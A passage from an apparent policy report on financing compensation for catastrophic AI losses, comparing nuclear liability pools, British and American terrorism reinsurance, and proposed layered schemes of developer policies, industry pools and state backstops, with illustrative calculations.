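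But a rival acting alone would not spend $20 million a year on inspecting the developer to save $12.5 million, and each of the four might wait for another to do it. A joint inspection body solves this by dividing the cost. It would still need the developer's cooperation, which is easier to get in the nuclear industry, where many owners sell power in different regions and lose little by sharing how they maintain a pump. AI developers compete for the same customers and would worry about inspectors learning how they train their models. Friedman points out that many of the largest American law firms jointly own mutuals despite competing fiercely. Their insurer has to understand the firms' mistakes, but those would help a competitor less than a record of a failed training run would.

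All this assumes that victims can successfully sue the developer at fault. Friedman accepts that the scheme has little effect if courts rarely hold developers liable, because the other developers would have little liability to share.

### Five members instead of 95

If one of the 95 reactors' owners defaulted, the second layer would lose about 1% of its money. In a pool of five AI developers, the first default removes a fifth. The others can make up the difference only by paying more, which makes the next default likelier:

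- With four able to pay, each owes $3.75 billion.
- With three, each owes $5 billion.
- With two, each owes $7.5 billion.

The $3.75 billion equals 23% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, when the company made a large loss. Members could spread the payments over several years, as reactor owners would, but victims would then have to wait unless someone lent the pool the money.

The developers would probably all be in financial trouble at the same time. A disaster bad enough to ruin one might also frighten investors and customers away from the others, and governments might order every developer to stop work during an investigation. The problem is milder in nuclear power. A serious accident could lead regulators to shut down similar reactors, but a reactor owner generally has other power stations or captive customers to fall back on. An AI developer that depends on raising money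 every year to train its next model could fail within months.

A cap on each member's payment would stop one disaster from bankrupting the careful companies, which is why Price-Anderson has one. But it would also limit the pool's total, bringing back the gap in coverage that the pool was supposed to fill. If each of five developers could owe at most $2 billion, the pool could raise $10 billion, or $8 billion if the company at fault had collapsed.

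### When rivals cooperate

American antitrust law prohibits agreements that restrict competition. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of an antitrust investigation may deter AI companies from working together on safety even where doing so would clearly help.

The fear of antitrust liability is reasonable. ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, notes that the Justice Department believes exchanging information can itself be a violation, even if nobody fixes a price. ProMarket's example is Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview. Members can use the model to secure their systems before their rivals can, and a court might treat excluding those rivals as an illegal boycott.

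A developers' mutual would do similar things on a larger scale. It would collect confidential information from every leading company, agree on common rules and decide who could join. If it required members to test each new model for 90 days before release, the rule could prevent an accident. But it would also keep a cheaper model off the market for three months while the members who voted for the rule sold older, more expensive ones.

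Friedman thinks that genuine safety agreements would probably survive the rule of reason, under which courts weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. The law creating the scheme could remove the doubt with an explicit antitrust exemption, which Congress would have to draw narrowly. An exemption for sharing incident reports, test methods and safety tools would cover much of what a mutual needs. It would be safer for a public body to set rules on when members could release models and to hear appeals from newcomers that the mutual had rejected.

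### Who stays outside

Reactors that generate less than 100 megawatts do not contribute to Price-Anderson's second layer, and their owners need no more than $74 million of private insurance. The federal government would pay for damage above the required insurance, up to a combined total of $560 million. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a planned design with six reactors of 77 megawatts each. One $74 million policy would cover all six, and taxpayers would provide up to $486 million.

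An AI pool would need a similar threshold, because a start-up can't promise $3 billion. But a small developer may still create a large risk. It could adapt a powerful open-weight model without training its own, and its computing bill would be a poor guide to the damage the adapted model could do. The pool could hold the original developer responsible for such models, but that developer might be abroad.

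Foreign companies are a smaller problem for nuclear power than for AI, because nobody can run a reactor in the United States without the NRC's permission. An American law could require foreign AI companies to join the pool before selling to American customers, but like a mandate or a levy, it would miss a foreign developer that gives its model away. Customers might also switch to cheaper models from such developers if only pool members had to contribute.

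### Counting accidents

A nuclear reactor stays in one place, under one regulator, and most of the damage from an accident falls on the surrounding region. Instruments can detect a release of radioactive material and help locate its source. An AI model, by contrast, can run in thousands of copies in many countries, and the company that trained it may not know where they all are.

That makes it hard to say what counts as one accident. In the earlier example, a flaw in a shared model cost 2,000 deployers $10 million each. If the law treated this as a single event, a pool the size of Price-Anderson's could pay $16.3 billion of the $20 billion. If it treated each deployer's loss as a separate event, each would fall far below $500 million and the second layer would pay nothing. The law would have to treat losses with a common cause as one event, and victims or investigators would have to show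 that the same flaw caused them.

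## Terrorism pools and the state as payer of last resort

A pool of AI developers can pay only as much as its members can afford. If a disaster costs more, the victims or the state bear the rest. Governments faced a similar choice over terrorism when insurers stopped covering attacks on commercial property, first in Britain in the 1990s and then in the United States after September 2001. Both governments now back insurers against the largest losses, but only Britain charges for this backing in advance.

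### How terrorism cover disappeared

On 10 April 1992 an IRA bomb wrecked the Baltic Exchange in the City of London, killing three people and causing hundreds of millions of pounds of damage. Later that year reinsurers said they would stop covering terrorist attacks on British commercial property, and insurers were unwilling to carry the risk alone. By the time a second large bomb devastated nearby Bishopsgate in April 1993, the government had agreed to back a new reinsurer, Pool Re, so that property in London could still be insured.

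Before the attacks of September 2001, American insurers normally included terrorism in business policies at no extra charge, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)*. Insurers now provide silent cover for AI in much the same way. The attacks cost insurers about $60 billion in current dollars, and insurers and reinsurers cut back terrorism cover. The Congressional Research Service's 2019 report *Terrorism Risk Insurance* says that cover was largely unavailable for most of 2002.

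The damage spread because banks' loan terms required cover that borrowers could no longer buy. Trout and colleagues report that this halted major construction projects. Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in November 2002.

Insurers have started adding AI exclusions before a catastrophe rather than after one. This protects them from unexpected losses like those from the September 11 attacks. But if customers' contracts require AI cover that nobody sells, projects could stall even without a catastrophe.

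### Pool Re

Most insurers of British commercial property belong to Pool Re and own it jointly. They must offer terrorism cover to any commercial property customer who asks for it, and they reinsure that cover with Pool Re. After an attack, the money comes from three places in turn:

1. Each insurer pays the first part of its losses, called its retention, which depends on its share of the market.
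2. Pool Re pays the rest from its reserves, which have grown to several billion pounds since 1993. It also buys private reinsurance, and in 2019 it arranged a catastrophe bond for terrorism.
3. If that money runs out, the Treasury provides more, with no fixed limit, and Pool Re repays it from later premiums.

Pool Re pays the Treasury for its guarantee whether or not the guarantee is used. Under a 2015 agreement, the Treasury receives half of Pool Re's premiums and a quarter of any surplus. The Treasury has never had to provide money.

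Suppose insurers' retentions total £300 million and Pool Re can draw on £7 billion. If an attack caused £10 billion in insured losses, the Treasury would have to lend the remaining £2.7 billion. If Pool Re could put £300 million of its premiums toward the loan each year, repayment would take nine years.

This resembles the loans that Jaffee and Russell proposed for insurers after a catastrophe, but a debt-free newcomer is less likely to undercut the borrower because most insurers share the debt. Building owners will still need terrorism cover in nine years. Frontier AI developers are a worse credit risk, because the disaster that made them borrow could also end their business.

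### The American program

The United States has no standing fund. Insurers must offer terrorism cover to their commercial customers, and the Treasury promises to share the losses from an attack. Naamane (2025), in *Terrorism Risk Insurance Act*, a statement to Congress for its auditor, the Government Accountability Office, sets out the terms:

1. The Treasury Secretary certifies that the event was an act of terrorism.
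2. Insured losses across the industry must exceed $200 million.
3. Each insurer pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums for the types of insurance in the program.
4. Above the deductible, the government pays 80% of the insurer's losses and the insurer pays 20%.
5. Once insured losses across the industry reach $100 billion in a year, neither has to pay any more.

Take an insurer with $2 billion of relevant premiums and a $3 billion loss from a certified attack. (These figures are illustrative.)

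- The deductible is 20% of $2 billion, or $400 million.
- That leaves $2.6 billion, of which the insurer pays 20%, or $520 million.
- The insurer pays $920 million in all, and the government pays the other $2.08 billion.

The Treasury then has to recover some of its money through surcharges on commercial insurance policies across the country. If insurers' own payments total less than a set amount, about $53 billion for 2025, the Treasury must recover the difference from policyholders, and it must collect 140% of what it is recovering. If the insurer in the example were the only one with losses, the Treasury would collect $2.9 billion from policyholders, about $830 million more than it paid out.

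Taxpayers are more exposed in a larger attack. The Treasury would not have to recover about $7 billion of its spending on a $60 billion insured loss, or about $47 billion on a $100 billion loss. It could choose to recover that money too, but the surcharge for doing so can't exceed 3% of premiums a year.

Congress has reduced the government's share over time. Between 2003 and 2020 the industry-wide trigger rose from $5 million to $200 million, and the deductible rose from 7% of premiums to 20%. A higher trigger can hurt small insurers. An insurer with $50 million of premiums has a $10 million deductible, but if it lost $150 million and no other insurer had losses, it would receive nothing because the total would be below the trigger.

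The program expires at the end of 2027. The Senate voted on 28 September 2026 to extend it until 2034 (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*), and the House had passed its own extension in June. The two bills differ on some thresholds (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*). House leaders scheduled a vote on the Senate's version for 8 December (Newsroom America, 2026, *House Returns Tuesday to Vote on Postal Facility Namings*).

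### What the program did to cover and to care

The US Treasury concluded in 2024 that terrorism cover was generally available and affordable, and most owners of commercial property buy it. Naamane warns that insurers would probably limit cover or leave some markets if the program ended.

This is good evidence that the program works alongside a healthy market, but weaker evidence that it created one. No attack has triggered the program, and private catastrophe cover tends to return anyway as memories of a disaster fade. Many of the warnings also come from insurers, who receive the government's reinsurance without paying for it in advance. Still, cover was scarce in 2002, and lenders needed it sooner than the market was likely to recover without help.

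Trout and colleagues call the program a straight subsidy and say there is evidence that it has created moral hazard, citing a 2011 study of corporate terrorism insurance by Erwann Michel-Kerjan and Paul Raschky. Moral hazard could arise because an insurer that has used up its deductible bears only 20 cents of each further dollar of loss, so it has less reason to avoid insuring ten towers on one street.

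If the government paid 80% of an insurer's AI losses above a deductible, insurers could be encouraged to take on more exposure to the same model, which is what makes the risk hard to insure. Suppose an insurer's existing policies would already take it past its deductible if a widely used model failed. It then sells $10 million policies to another 100 deployers of that model. If all 100 lost the full amount, they would claim $1 billion, of which the insurer would bear $200 million. A program for AI would need to limit how much of one model's risk an insurer could pass to the government, or charge the insurer more as that risk grew.

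Captive insurers could exploit the formula more directly. Warshawsky, a former Treasury official, asks in the opinion article *Renew the terrorism risk insurance program* for special rules to stop them from gaming the federal reinsurance. A captive that collects $10 million in premiums has a deductible of $2 million. If it covered a $1 billion loss for its owner, the government would pay about $798 million. An ordinary insurer with $2 billion of premiums would receive $480 million for the same loss. If frontier developers used captives, a government that copied the American formula could end up carrying most of their risk.

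The surcharges don't make anyone more careful either, because every commercial policyholder pays them. A bakery in Ohio would help pay for an attack on a New York office tower, and the owner of a badly protected tower would pay the same rate as the owner of a well-protected one.

### The bailout that everyone expects

A government can create moral hazard even if it promises nothing. If a disaster ruins thousands of families or threatens the banking system, politicians will find it hard to refuse help, and people know this beforehand. Those who expect relief buy less insurance, an effect economists call charity hazard. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, argues that governments cannot credibly commit to staying out, so they are always exposed to these losses.

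In the shared-model example, each deployer's expected loss from the failure is $20,000 a year. If a deployer expects the government to cover half, insurance is worth only about $10,000 a year to it. The insurer would have to charge far more than $20,000 because of the capital it needs, so the deployer would probably not buy the insurance.

Only eleven days after the September 2001 attacks, Congress gave American airlines $5 billion in cash and up to $10 billion in loan guarantees, and limited their liability for the attacks to their insurance cover. It also created a fund that paid about $7 billion to injured people and the families of the dead. Many victims received money sooner than they would have through the courts. But the airlines had paid nothing beforehand for this protection, and because Congress arranged it after the attacks, the government could not make it conditional on precautions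 such as stronger cockpit doors.

Frontier AI developers could reasonably expect similar treatment, given how much of the stock market's recent growth depends on AI. Trout and colleagues argue that committing in advance would let the government set terms in return, such as security requirements, transparency or premiums. The government could also help insurers set prices by giving them summary scores from classified tests of whether models assist with biological or cyber attacks. Private evaluators can't run those tests.

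So the American program's moral hazard has to be compared with that of an unspoken government promise to pay. A formal program can be better, but only if the government uses it to charge for coverage or impose conditions.

### Merck and the meaning of war

Even generous coverage is of little use if insurers and policyholders can't agree on whether an event qualifies. In June 2017, the NotPetya malware spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world. The American and British governments later blamed the Russian military. The drug maker Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property insurance, but its insurers refused to pay, citing exclusions for hostile or warlike acts.

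A New Jersey court sided with Merck, and an appeals court agreed in 2023 that the policy's war exclusion did not apply to this kind of cyberattack. The companies settled in January 2024, the day before the state's Supreme Court was due to hear the case, according to CSIS. That was six and a half years after the attack.

Merck's insurers had to prove that the exclusion applied, and American courts generally read unclear wording in the policyholder's favour. Claimants on a state backstop would lack these advantages. Under the terrorism program, the government owes nothing unless the Treasury Secretary decides that the event fits the definition, and the Act bars courts from reviewing that decision.

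An AI disaster would probably not fit. Naamane gives three reasons why even ordinary cyberattacks are hard to certify:

- The attack must be violent or dangerous to human life, property or infrastructure, and theft of data may not be.
- It must be part of an effort to coerce Americans or influence their government, while many attackers only want money.
- The damage must occur in the United States or certain places outside it, but an American company's servers may be abroad.

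The Hugging Face break-in would probably have failed at least the second test, because no person was trying to coerce anyone. A faulty model update that ruined thousands of companies by accident would fail it too.

Pool Re covers only terrorism, which British law defines for this purpose by reference to organisations that use force or violence to influence or overthrow a government. In 2018 it extended its cover to physical damage from cyber terrorism, so it might pay if terrorists used an AI agent to set a factory on fire, but not if they used the agent to delete the factory's records.

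An insurer can also exclude a loss that the state backstop does not cover. It might refuse a claim because an AI agent caused the loss, while the Treasury might refuse to certify the event because no terrorist was involved.

### Who would certify an AI catastrophe

CSIS argues that, before a disaster, Congress would have to settle which kinds of model failure trigger the program, how large the total loss must be, and who decides. Otherwise, it expects lawsuits over the trigger to take up the program's first ten years.

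Adding up claims to see whether they pass a loss threshold takes months, even though the threshold looks like the easiest trigger to write down. After the CrowdStrike outage, Parametrix estimated direct losses long before insurers had settled the claims. A program could base a first payment on such an estimate, then adjust later payments to the actual claims. Insurers would have to accept that they might owe money back.

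Causation is harder to establish. If hospitals using the same model reported thousands of wrong drug doses over six weeks, investigators would need to know whether the model had changed, whether every hospital was using the changed version, and whether a separate fault in the hospitals' software had caused some of the errors. Most of that evidence would be in the developer's logs. A certifier without the power to demand them within days would have to rely on the developer to share them voluntarily.

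The choice of certifier also matters, because a Treasury Secretary would be deciding whether the Treasury had to pay. The Secretary might also face pressure to avoid blaming a leading American company, or to certify a doubtful event because voters wanted relief. One answer is for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tests AI models, to rule on the technical cause while the Treasury adds up the losses. A court or tribunal could hear appeals, as long as victims received some money while they waited.

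Deadlines for certification would also help. The Treasury never certified the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, and insurers had no date by which to expect a decision. The House's terrorism bill would tighten the certification timetable, according to Recamara (2026) in *APCIA backs House action on seven-year TRIA reauthorization*. PolicyRisk's *TRIA Program Reauthorization Act of 2026*, a summary written before the bill passed, describes a public notice within 30 days after the Treasury starts considering an event.

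### Trout's fee for training a model

Trout's 2024 paper proposes that the government insure developers directly. Anyone training a model above a set threshold of effective compute, meaning the number of calculations in the training run adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms, would have to join the scheme and pay a fee for each run. The government would promise to cover disasters too large for private insurers.

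The fee should reflect the risk, and Trout thinks the American nuclear program got this wrong. The government charged reactor operators according to their plants' maximum power output, so running a plant more safely didn't lower the fee. For AI, a government agency would estimate the cost of each kind of disaster, and experts, surveyed regularly, would estimate its probability. If the experts put the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from a training run at 1 in 10,000, for example, the fee would be $100 million.

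The survey would have to include the developers because they know the most about their models, even though they have a reason to play down the danger. Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004. It rewards honest answers even when nobody can check whether they are right.

Each expert answers the question and also predicts how everyone else will answer. An answer earns a high score if it turns out to be more common than people predicted. Suppose 100 experts say whether the chance of a certain disaster is above 1 in 1,000:

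| Answer | Experts who gave it | Average prediction | Score: ln(actual ÷ predicted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 | 40% | 25% | +0.47 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 60% | 75% | −0.22 |

The minority does better here because its view was surprisingly common. (Experts also earn points for predicting the others' answers accurately.)

The method encourages honesty because people treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. An expert who believes the risk is high will usually expect more people to hold that view than an expert who believes it is low will. She therefore expects the group to underestimate how common her view is, so her honest answer is the one most likely to score well. This works only if she believes that most others are answering honestly.

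A developer might give up a small reward to save millions on its fee. Trout suggests making the rewards much larger, or ignoring a developer's answers when calculating its own fee. Under the second rule, a developer could influence only its rivals' fees, so it would have a reason to exaggerate the danger instead. To counter this, he would include far more independent experts than developers, fine anyone who colluded and reward whistleblowers.

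These measures might get experts to answer honestly, but their estimates could still be wrong. Estimates of the reactor accident rate once differed by a factor of 50, and a gap that large could mean a fee of $2 million instead of $100 million. Few independent experts would have seen the unreleased models they were judging. Trout himself wants more tests of the method before anyone relies on it.

His fee could also repeat part of the nuclear mistake. If the survey's questions describe models only by the computing power used to train them, careful and careless developers will pay the same for training runs of the same size. For the fee to give developers a reason to improve, the survey would need to cover each developer's safeguards.

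Trout would spend some of the money on safety research through quadratic financing. Developers contribute to projects they choose, and the government adds more to projects with many supporters. Each project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If four developers each give $1 million, the project receives (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)² = $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million. If a single developer gives all $4 million, the government adds nothing. This rewards developers for funding research that helps all of them, although they could cheat by agreeing to support one another's projects.

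Trout acknowledges that the government could not compensate anyone for human extinction, because it would not survive to pay. For risks of that kind, his scheme is in effect a tax on dangerous activity.

### Preparing the backstop before it is needed

CSIS proposes a more cautious approach. Developers and their insurers would cover the first losses, perhaps $500 million, and the industry would share the next layer, in the low tens of billions. The government would pay only above that, on the model of the nuclear system. Congress would prepare the law now but wait to set the terms until a national database of AI incidents had collected enough evidence.

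Abraham and Sharkey think fears about insuring AI are exaggerated. CSIS replies that if Abraham and Sharkey are right, the backstop would cost nothing because it would never be triggered. That is too optimistic, because a backstop can change what insurers and developers do long before anyone collects on it. No event has triggered the terrorism program either, yet Trout and colleagues still see moral hazard there. Charging a fee for the backstop would address this problem better than hoping that nobody claims.

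Incident data will show how often chatbots give bad advice or agents pay the wrong invoice, but it may include no catastrophes, so waiting for more of it may not help insurers estimate catastrophic losses. The federal government already requires insurers to estimate what hypothetical terrorist attacks would cost them. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs*, proposes requiring similar estimates for the most severe AI risks.

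The Treasury already models events that look a lot like an AI failure. The Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) includes scenarios for a ransomware attack on an email provider and the sudden loss of the digital certificates that browsers use to check websites' identities. For an AI scenario, the Treasury could ask every insurer what it would owe if a leading model provider's agents sent payments to the wrong accounts for three days. Together, the answers would show whether several insurers relied on the same reinsurer and how much of the loss no policy covered.

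This is probably the cheapest of the proposals, and the government could run the exercise before deciding whether to promise any money. But insurers often don't know which models their customers use, so the first estimates would be rough. The exercise also estimates only how much a disaster would cost, not how likely it is, and Trout's fee requires both.

### Whether a backstop is a liability shield

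President Trump's Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September 2026 that the government would not give AI companies a "liability shield", according to *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026). He accused the companies of warning that AI might destroy the world while asking the government to remove their liability, which he called "good business for them, bad business for the American people". Anthropic had not asked for its liability to be removed in its June framework.

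By November the administration had softened its approach to enforcement. Its AI task force urged agencies to encourage companies to report serious incidents by limiting their regulatory liability for at least 12 months (Eastland, *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*, 2026). This limit would apply to regulators' penalties and not to victims' lawsuits, so it was not the shield that Bessent had refused.

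A backstop with a proper price is not a shield either. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a $20 billion loss and could pay $5 billion before going bankrupt. A safeguard would halve the chance, which would reduce the expected loss by $100 million a year. (These figures are illustrative.)

| Arrangement | Victims receive | Developer's yearly fee | What the safeguard saves the developer per year |
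|---|---|---|---|
| Complete liability shield | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| No government help | $5bn | $0 | $25m |
| Free backstop above $5bn | $20bn | $0 | $25m |
| Backstop above $5bn with an accurate fee | $20bn | $150m | $100m |

With an accurate fee, the developer gains as much from the safeguard as society does. The free backstop pays the victims but leaves the developer no more careful than it was without government help. If the government charged only a tenth of the accurate fee, the safeguard would save the developer $32.5 million a year, and taxpayers would subsidize the developer by $135 million a year.

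Bessent's objection has more force if the law also caps what the developer owes. A developer with $30 billion of assets could pay for the $20 billion loss. If its liability stopped at $5 billion, the government would be protecting its shareholders from the other $15 billion, with only the fee in return. Congress could avoid this by leaving the developer fully liable and letting the government reclaim from it whatever it had paid to victims. Victims would still get their money promptly, and the government would bear only the part of the loss that the developer could not.

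## A layered scheme for frontier AI, tested on three losses

Private policies, industry pools and state backstops each run out, or become too expensive, at a different size of loss. Several proposals therefore stack them. The developer's insurer pays for a small loss, the rest of the industry contributes to a larger one, and the government helps only with the largest. How much victims receive depends on where each layer starts and stops, and on what they must prove before each one pays.

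### The published designs

Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, proposed three tiers for the United States. Frontier developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry-run pool would absorb recurring losses short of catastrophe, and the federal government would reinsure rare, extreme losses. Stetler argues that federal reinsurance has kept other volatile markets working, and draws on examples from crop, flood, medical malpractice, nuclear and terrorism insurance.

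In July 2026 Trout and colleagues sketched a "coverage tower", with private money in the lower layers and government money above. Besides ordinary insurance, the private money could come from a mutual owned by the developers and from catastrophe bonds, though such bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover. They describe the tower's proportions as illustrative. CSIS says their sketch for AI has roughly $500 million in private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. However, the figures in Trout and colleagues' report, $500 million and about $13 billion, are for the nuclear scheme, so they don't show what AI companies could pay.

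Both designs have a private insurer pay first, but Stetler's pool would use the industry's money for routine losses, while the mutual in the tower would use it for catastrophes. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) is closer to Stetler, describing groups of similar companies that would cover their own small, frequent losses and buy protection against extreme ones. If the industry's money doesn't cover catastrophes, the government has to start paying much sooner.

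The designs also differ in who sets the price. In Stetler's design, private insurers would price the compulsory policy, and the government could influence developers' behavior through eligibility criteria that it could change. In the tower, insurers would price the lowest layer and investors would price the bonds, while the government could charge premiums for its promise.

Eligibility criteria spare the government from calculating an exact premium, but they can deprive victims of compensation if a developer loses its federal cover and then causes a disaster. The law would have to make the government pay those victims anyway and then pursue the developer for the money, as British motor insurers do when a customer has broken the policy's terms.

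Nobody has built either design. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* attributes the lack of a government backstop partly to politics, since no AI disaster has yet forced governments and insurers to agree on one.

### One scheme and three losses

The following scheme, whose figures are illustrative, combines the layers in a form simple enough to test:

1. The developer's compulsory policy pays the first $1 billion.
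2. The frontier developers together pay the next $15 billion, about as much as American reactor owners promise one another.
3. Between $16 billion and $100 billion, the state pays 80% and the developer at fault owes 20%.
4. Nobody owes anything above $100 billion.

The 80% share and the $100 billion cap match those the Code of Federal Regulations sets for the American terrorism program, but in that program insurers bear the other 20%.

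| Who pays | Loss A, $400m | Loss B, $30bn | Loss C, $300bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | $0.4bn | $1bn | $1bn |
| Industry | $0 | $15bn | $15bn |
| State | $0 | $11.2bn | $67.2bn |
| Developer at fault | $0 | $2.8bn | $16.8bn |
| Nobody | $0 | $0 | $200bn |

**Loss A** has a known developer, and the policy pays the full loss. The compulsory limit matters even here, because the loss exceeds OpenAI's reported AI cover by $100 million.

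**Loss B** comes from a single model defect that costs 3,000 deployers $10 million each. The policy and the industry pay $16 billion, which leaves $14 billion. The state pays 80% of that, or $11.2 billion, and the developer owes $2.8 billion. If the developer is bankrupt, the deployers get $27.2 billion, about 91% of their losses. (This assumes that the other developers cover its share of the industry layer.)

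That result depends on the developer being liable, which American law has not settled. If courts held the deployers liable instead, the developer's policy would pay nothing. The deployers' own policies might not pay either if insurers follow Trout and colleagues' advice to exclude losses from failures at model providers until they can handle the accumulation risk. That advice makes sense for an insurer with thousands of customers on one model, but it leaves those customers relying on the developer's layers.

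**Loss C** is large but not far beyond what the American government has already considered. Carpenter and his co-authors cite a scenario, modelled for the terrorism program, in which a terrorist attack on nuclear plants causes more than $240 billion in losses.

If the developer is known and solvent, the victims of loss C get $100 billion, a third of what they lost. But the developer would owe $16.8 billion, slightly more than Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026. If the industry layer had five equal members, the developer would owe another $3 billion as its share of that layer. The developer would more likely go bankrupt, in which case the victims would get $83.2 billion.

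If nobody can identify the developer, there is no policy to claim on. Assume that the industry layer also pays for untraced harm, as a guarantee fund would. The victims then get $15 billion from the industry, and the rest depends on how the law triggers the state layer:

- If the event itself is enough, the state adds $67.2 billion and the victims get $82.2 billion.
- If the state pays only when an insured party is liable, the victims get $15 billion, or 5% of their losses.

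Identifying a bankrupt developer adds only $1 billion, the amount of its policy, to victims' compensation under the event trigger, but $68.2 billion under the liability trigger. If a government copied the form of liability insurance for its own layer, victims' compensation would therefore depend on a criminal investigation that might never succeed.

### Which assumption matters most

The table changes one assumption at a time. In every row the state layer begins where the industry layer ends.

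| Change to the scheme | State's bill for B | Victims of B get, developer bankrupt | Victims of C get, developer bankrupt | Victims of C get, nobody identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $11.2bn | $27.2bn | $83.2bn | $82.2bn |
| Policy limit of $300m | $11.8bn | $27.1bn | $83.1bn | $82.8bn |
| Industry layer of $8bn | $16.8bn | $25.8bn | $81.8bn | $80.8bn |
| Cap of $200bn | $11.2bn | $27.2bn | $163.2bn | $162.2bn |
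| State pays only if an insured party is liable | $11.2bn | $27.2bn | $83.2bn | $15bn |

If the developer is known, only the policy limit matters for loss A. A policy with a $300 million limit would pay that amount, and the industry layer would pay the remaining $100 million.

The law could tie the insurance requirement to what the market offers instead of naming a fixed limit. For large reactors, the U.S. Code requires the "maximum amount available at reasonable cost and on reasonable terms" from private insurers. A similar rule would suit AI, because a developer can't buy a $1 billion policy that nobody sells, and CSIS puts the visible ceiling on coverage for one developer in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The requirement would also rise automatically if insurers became willing to sell more coverage.

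Loss A shows a flaw in the scheme if nobody knows who caused the loss. The policy doesn't pay, and the industry layer starts only at $1 billion, so the victims of an untraced $400 million attack would get nothing, but the victims of an untraced $30 billion attack would get $26.2 billion under the event trigger. To avoid this, the industry layer would have to pay for untraced harm from the first dollar, or close to it.

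For loss B, the size of the industry layer largely determines the taxpayers' bill. If the four surviving developers each owed at most $2 billion, they could raise $8 billion, and the state would pay one and a half times what it would pay in the original scheme. If the pool handled only routine losses, there would be no industry layer and the state would pay $23.2 billion.

The industry might not pay its full share after a loss. If it owed $15 billion but paid only $8 billion, and the state layer still began at $16 billion, victims would be $7 billion short. For reactors, the U.S. Code lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) guarantee the owners' payments. In return, the NRC can take a claim on the reactor and its revenue, and an owner that doesn't repay can lose its licence. A developer that rents its computers has less for a government to seize, so an AI scheme might need to collect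 some of the money in advance.

The legal definition of a single event could reduce the cover even further. If the law counted each deployer's loss as a separate event, the 3,000 deployers would have only the policy to share, perhaps $1 billion for the year, and would have to pursue the developer for the other $29 billion.

For loss C, the cap matters most if investigators can identify the developer, and the trigger if they can't. Raising the cap to $200 billion gives victims another $80 billion, even if the developer is bankrupt. Doubling the industry layer to $30 billion gives them only $3 billion more, because most of the extra money replaces what the state would have paid.

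The higher cap more than doubles the state's bill, to $147.2 billion. An event trigger could also make the state pay billions for an attack that involved no AI. Better reporting would reduce that problem without narrowing the trigger. Eastland reports that the Trump administration's AI task force warned developers on 9 October to immediately disclose incidents involving their models. If developers comply, some victims who would otherwise have had no insurer to claim on will have one. The warning is unlikely to help when a criminal runs a downloaded model.

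### Who gets the money when there isn't enough

In loss C, even if the developer stays solvent, victims have only $100 billion to cover $300 billion of claims. If the scheme paid claims in full as they arrived, the money would run out after the first third, and later claimants would get nothing.

The American terrorism program divides the shortage among insurers. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Cap on annual liability*, the Treasury Secretary sets the share of losses that each insurer pays once the year's total passes $100 billion. Because the cap applies to a calendar year, two $80 billion disasters in the same year would fall under a single cap. The U.S. Treasury's rule on calculating those shares took effect in January 2010, more than seven years after the program began.

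Countries with nuclear power have thought more about dividing money among victims. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Priority Rules on Compensation for Nuclear Damage in National Legislation* (2026) lists their rules, which vary widely. Sweden reduces every claim by the same proportion. Spain pays first for deaths and injuries reported within three years, then for environmental repairs, and only then for lost property and income. The Netherlands reserves two-thirds of the operator's money for injured people and shares the rest between their unpaid claims and everyone else's.

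Suppose loss C consists of $90 billion in injury claims and $210 billion in other claims, and $100 billion is available. If the Dutch formula applied to all of the available money, the injured would get $66.7 billion from the reserved part. They would then share the remaining $33.3 billion with the other claimants in proportion to what each group was still owed.

| Rule | Injury claims ($90bn) | Other claims ($210bn) |
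|---|---|---|
| Equal cuts | $30bn (33%) | $70bn (33%) |
| Injury first | $90bn (100%) | $10bn (5%) |
| Two-thirds reserved for injury | $70bn (78%) | $30bn (14%) |

Paying injury claims first is easy to defend, because businesses can insure their property and spread their risks in ways that patients can't. But the owner of a small shop might then get five cents on the dollar and lose her home. The Dutch rule looks like a reasonable compromise for a disaster that both hurts people and destroys businesses. It would make little difference for a loss like B, where nearly all the damage could be financial. A more useful rule there might pay small claims in full before large ones, so that a dental practice would be paid before a bank with a $500 million claim.

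Insurers that have already paid victims will also want their money back. Slovenia groups reimbursement claims from health and social insurers with claims for other damage, so they don't compete for the money reserved for injuries. An AI scheme that treated insurers and uninsured victims alike could pay much of its money to companies that had collected premiums for the risk.

Some victims discover their losses late. A hospital may find out two years afterwards that an agent had altered its records. To leave money for such cases, Slovakia reserves 50% for claims from the first six months, 30% for claims up to the end of the second year, and 20% for claims up to the tenth. Victims can then recover very different shares of their losses depending on when they claim. If $100 billion were available for loss C, and victims claimed $200 billion in the first period, $40 billion in the second and $60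 billion in the third, they would get 25%, 75% and 33% of their losses. Money left over from one period passes to later periods but not to earlier ones. Paying everyone an equal percentage, with a reserve for late claims, would be fairer but slower.

The American nuclear law sets no order of payment in advance. The NRC has to propose a plan that allocates money among personal injuries, property damage and injuries that may appear later, and a court can approve, change or reject it. This lets officials fit the plan to the disaster, but it also gives every group of victims a reason to dispute the plan, and all of them wait for payment in the meantime.

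### Paying before anyone knows the total

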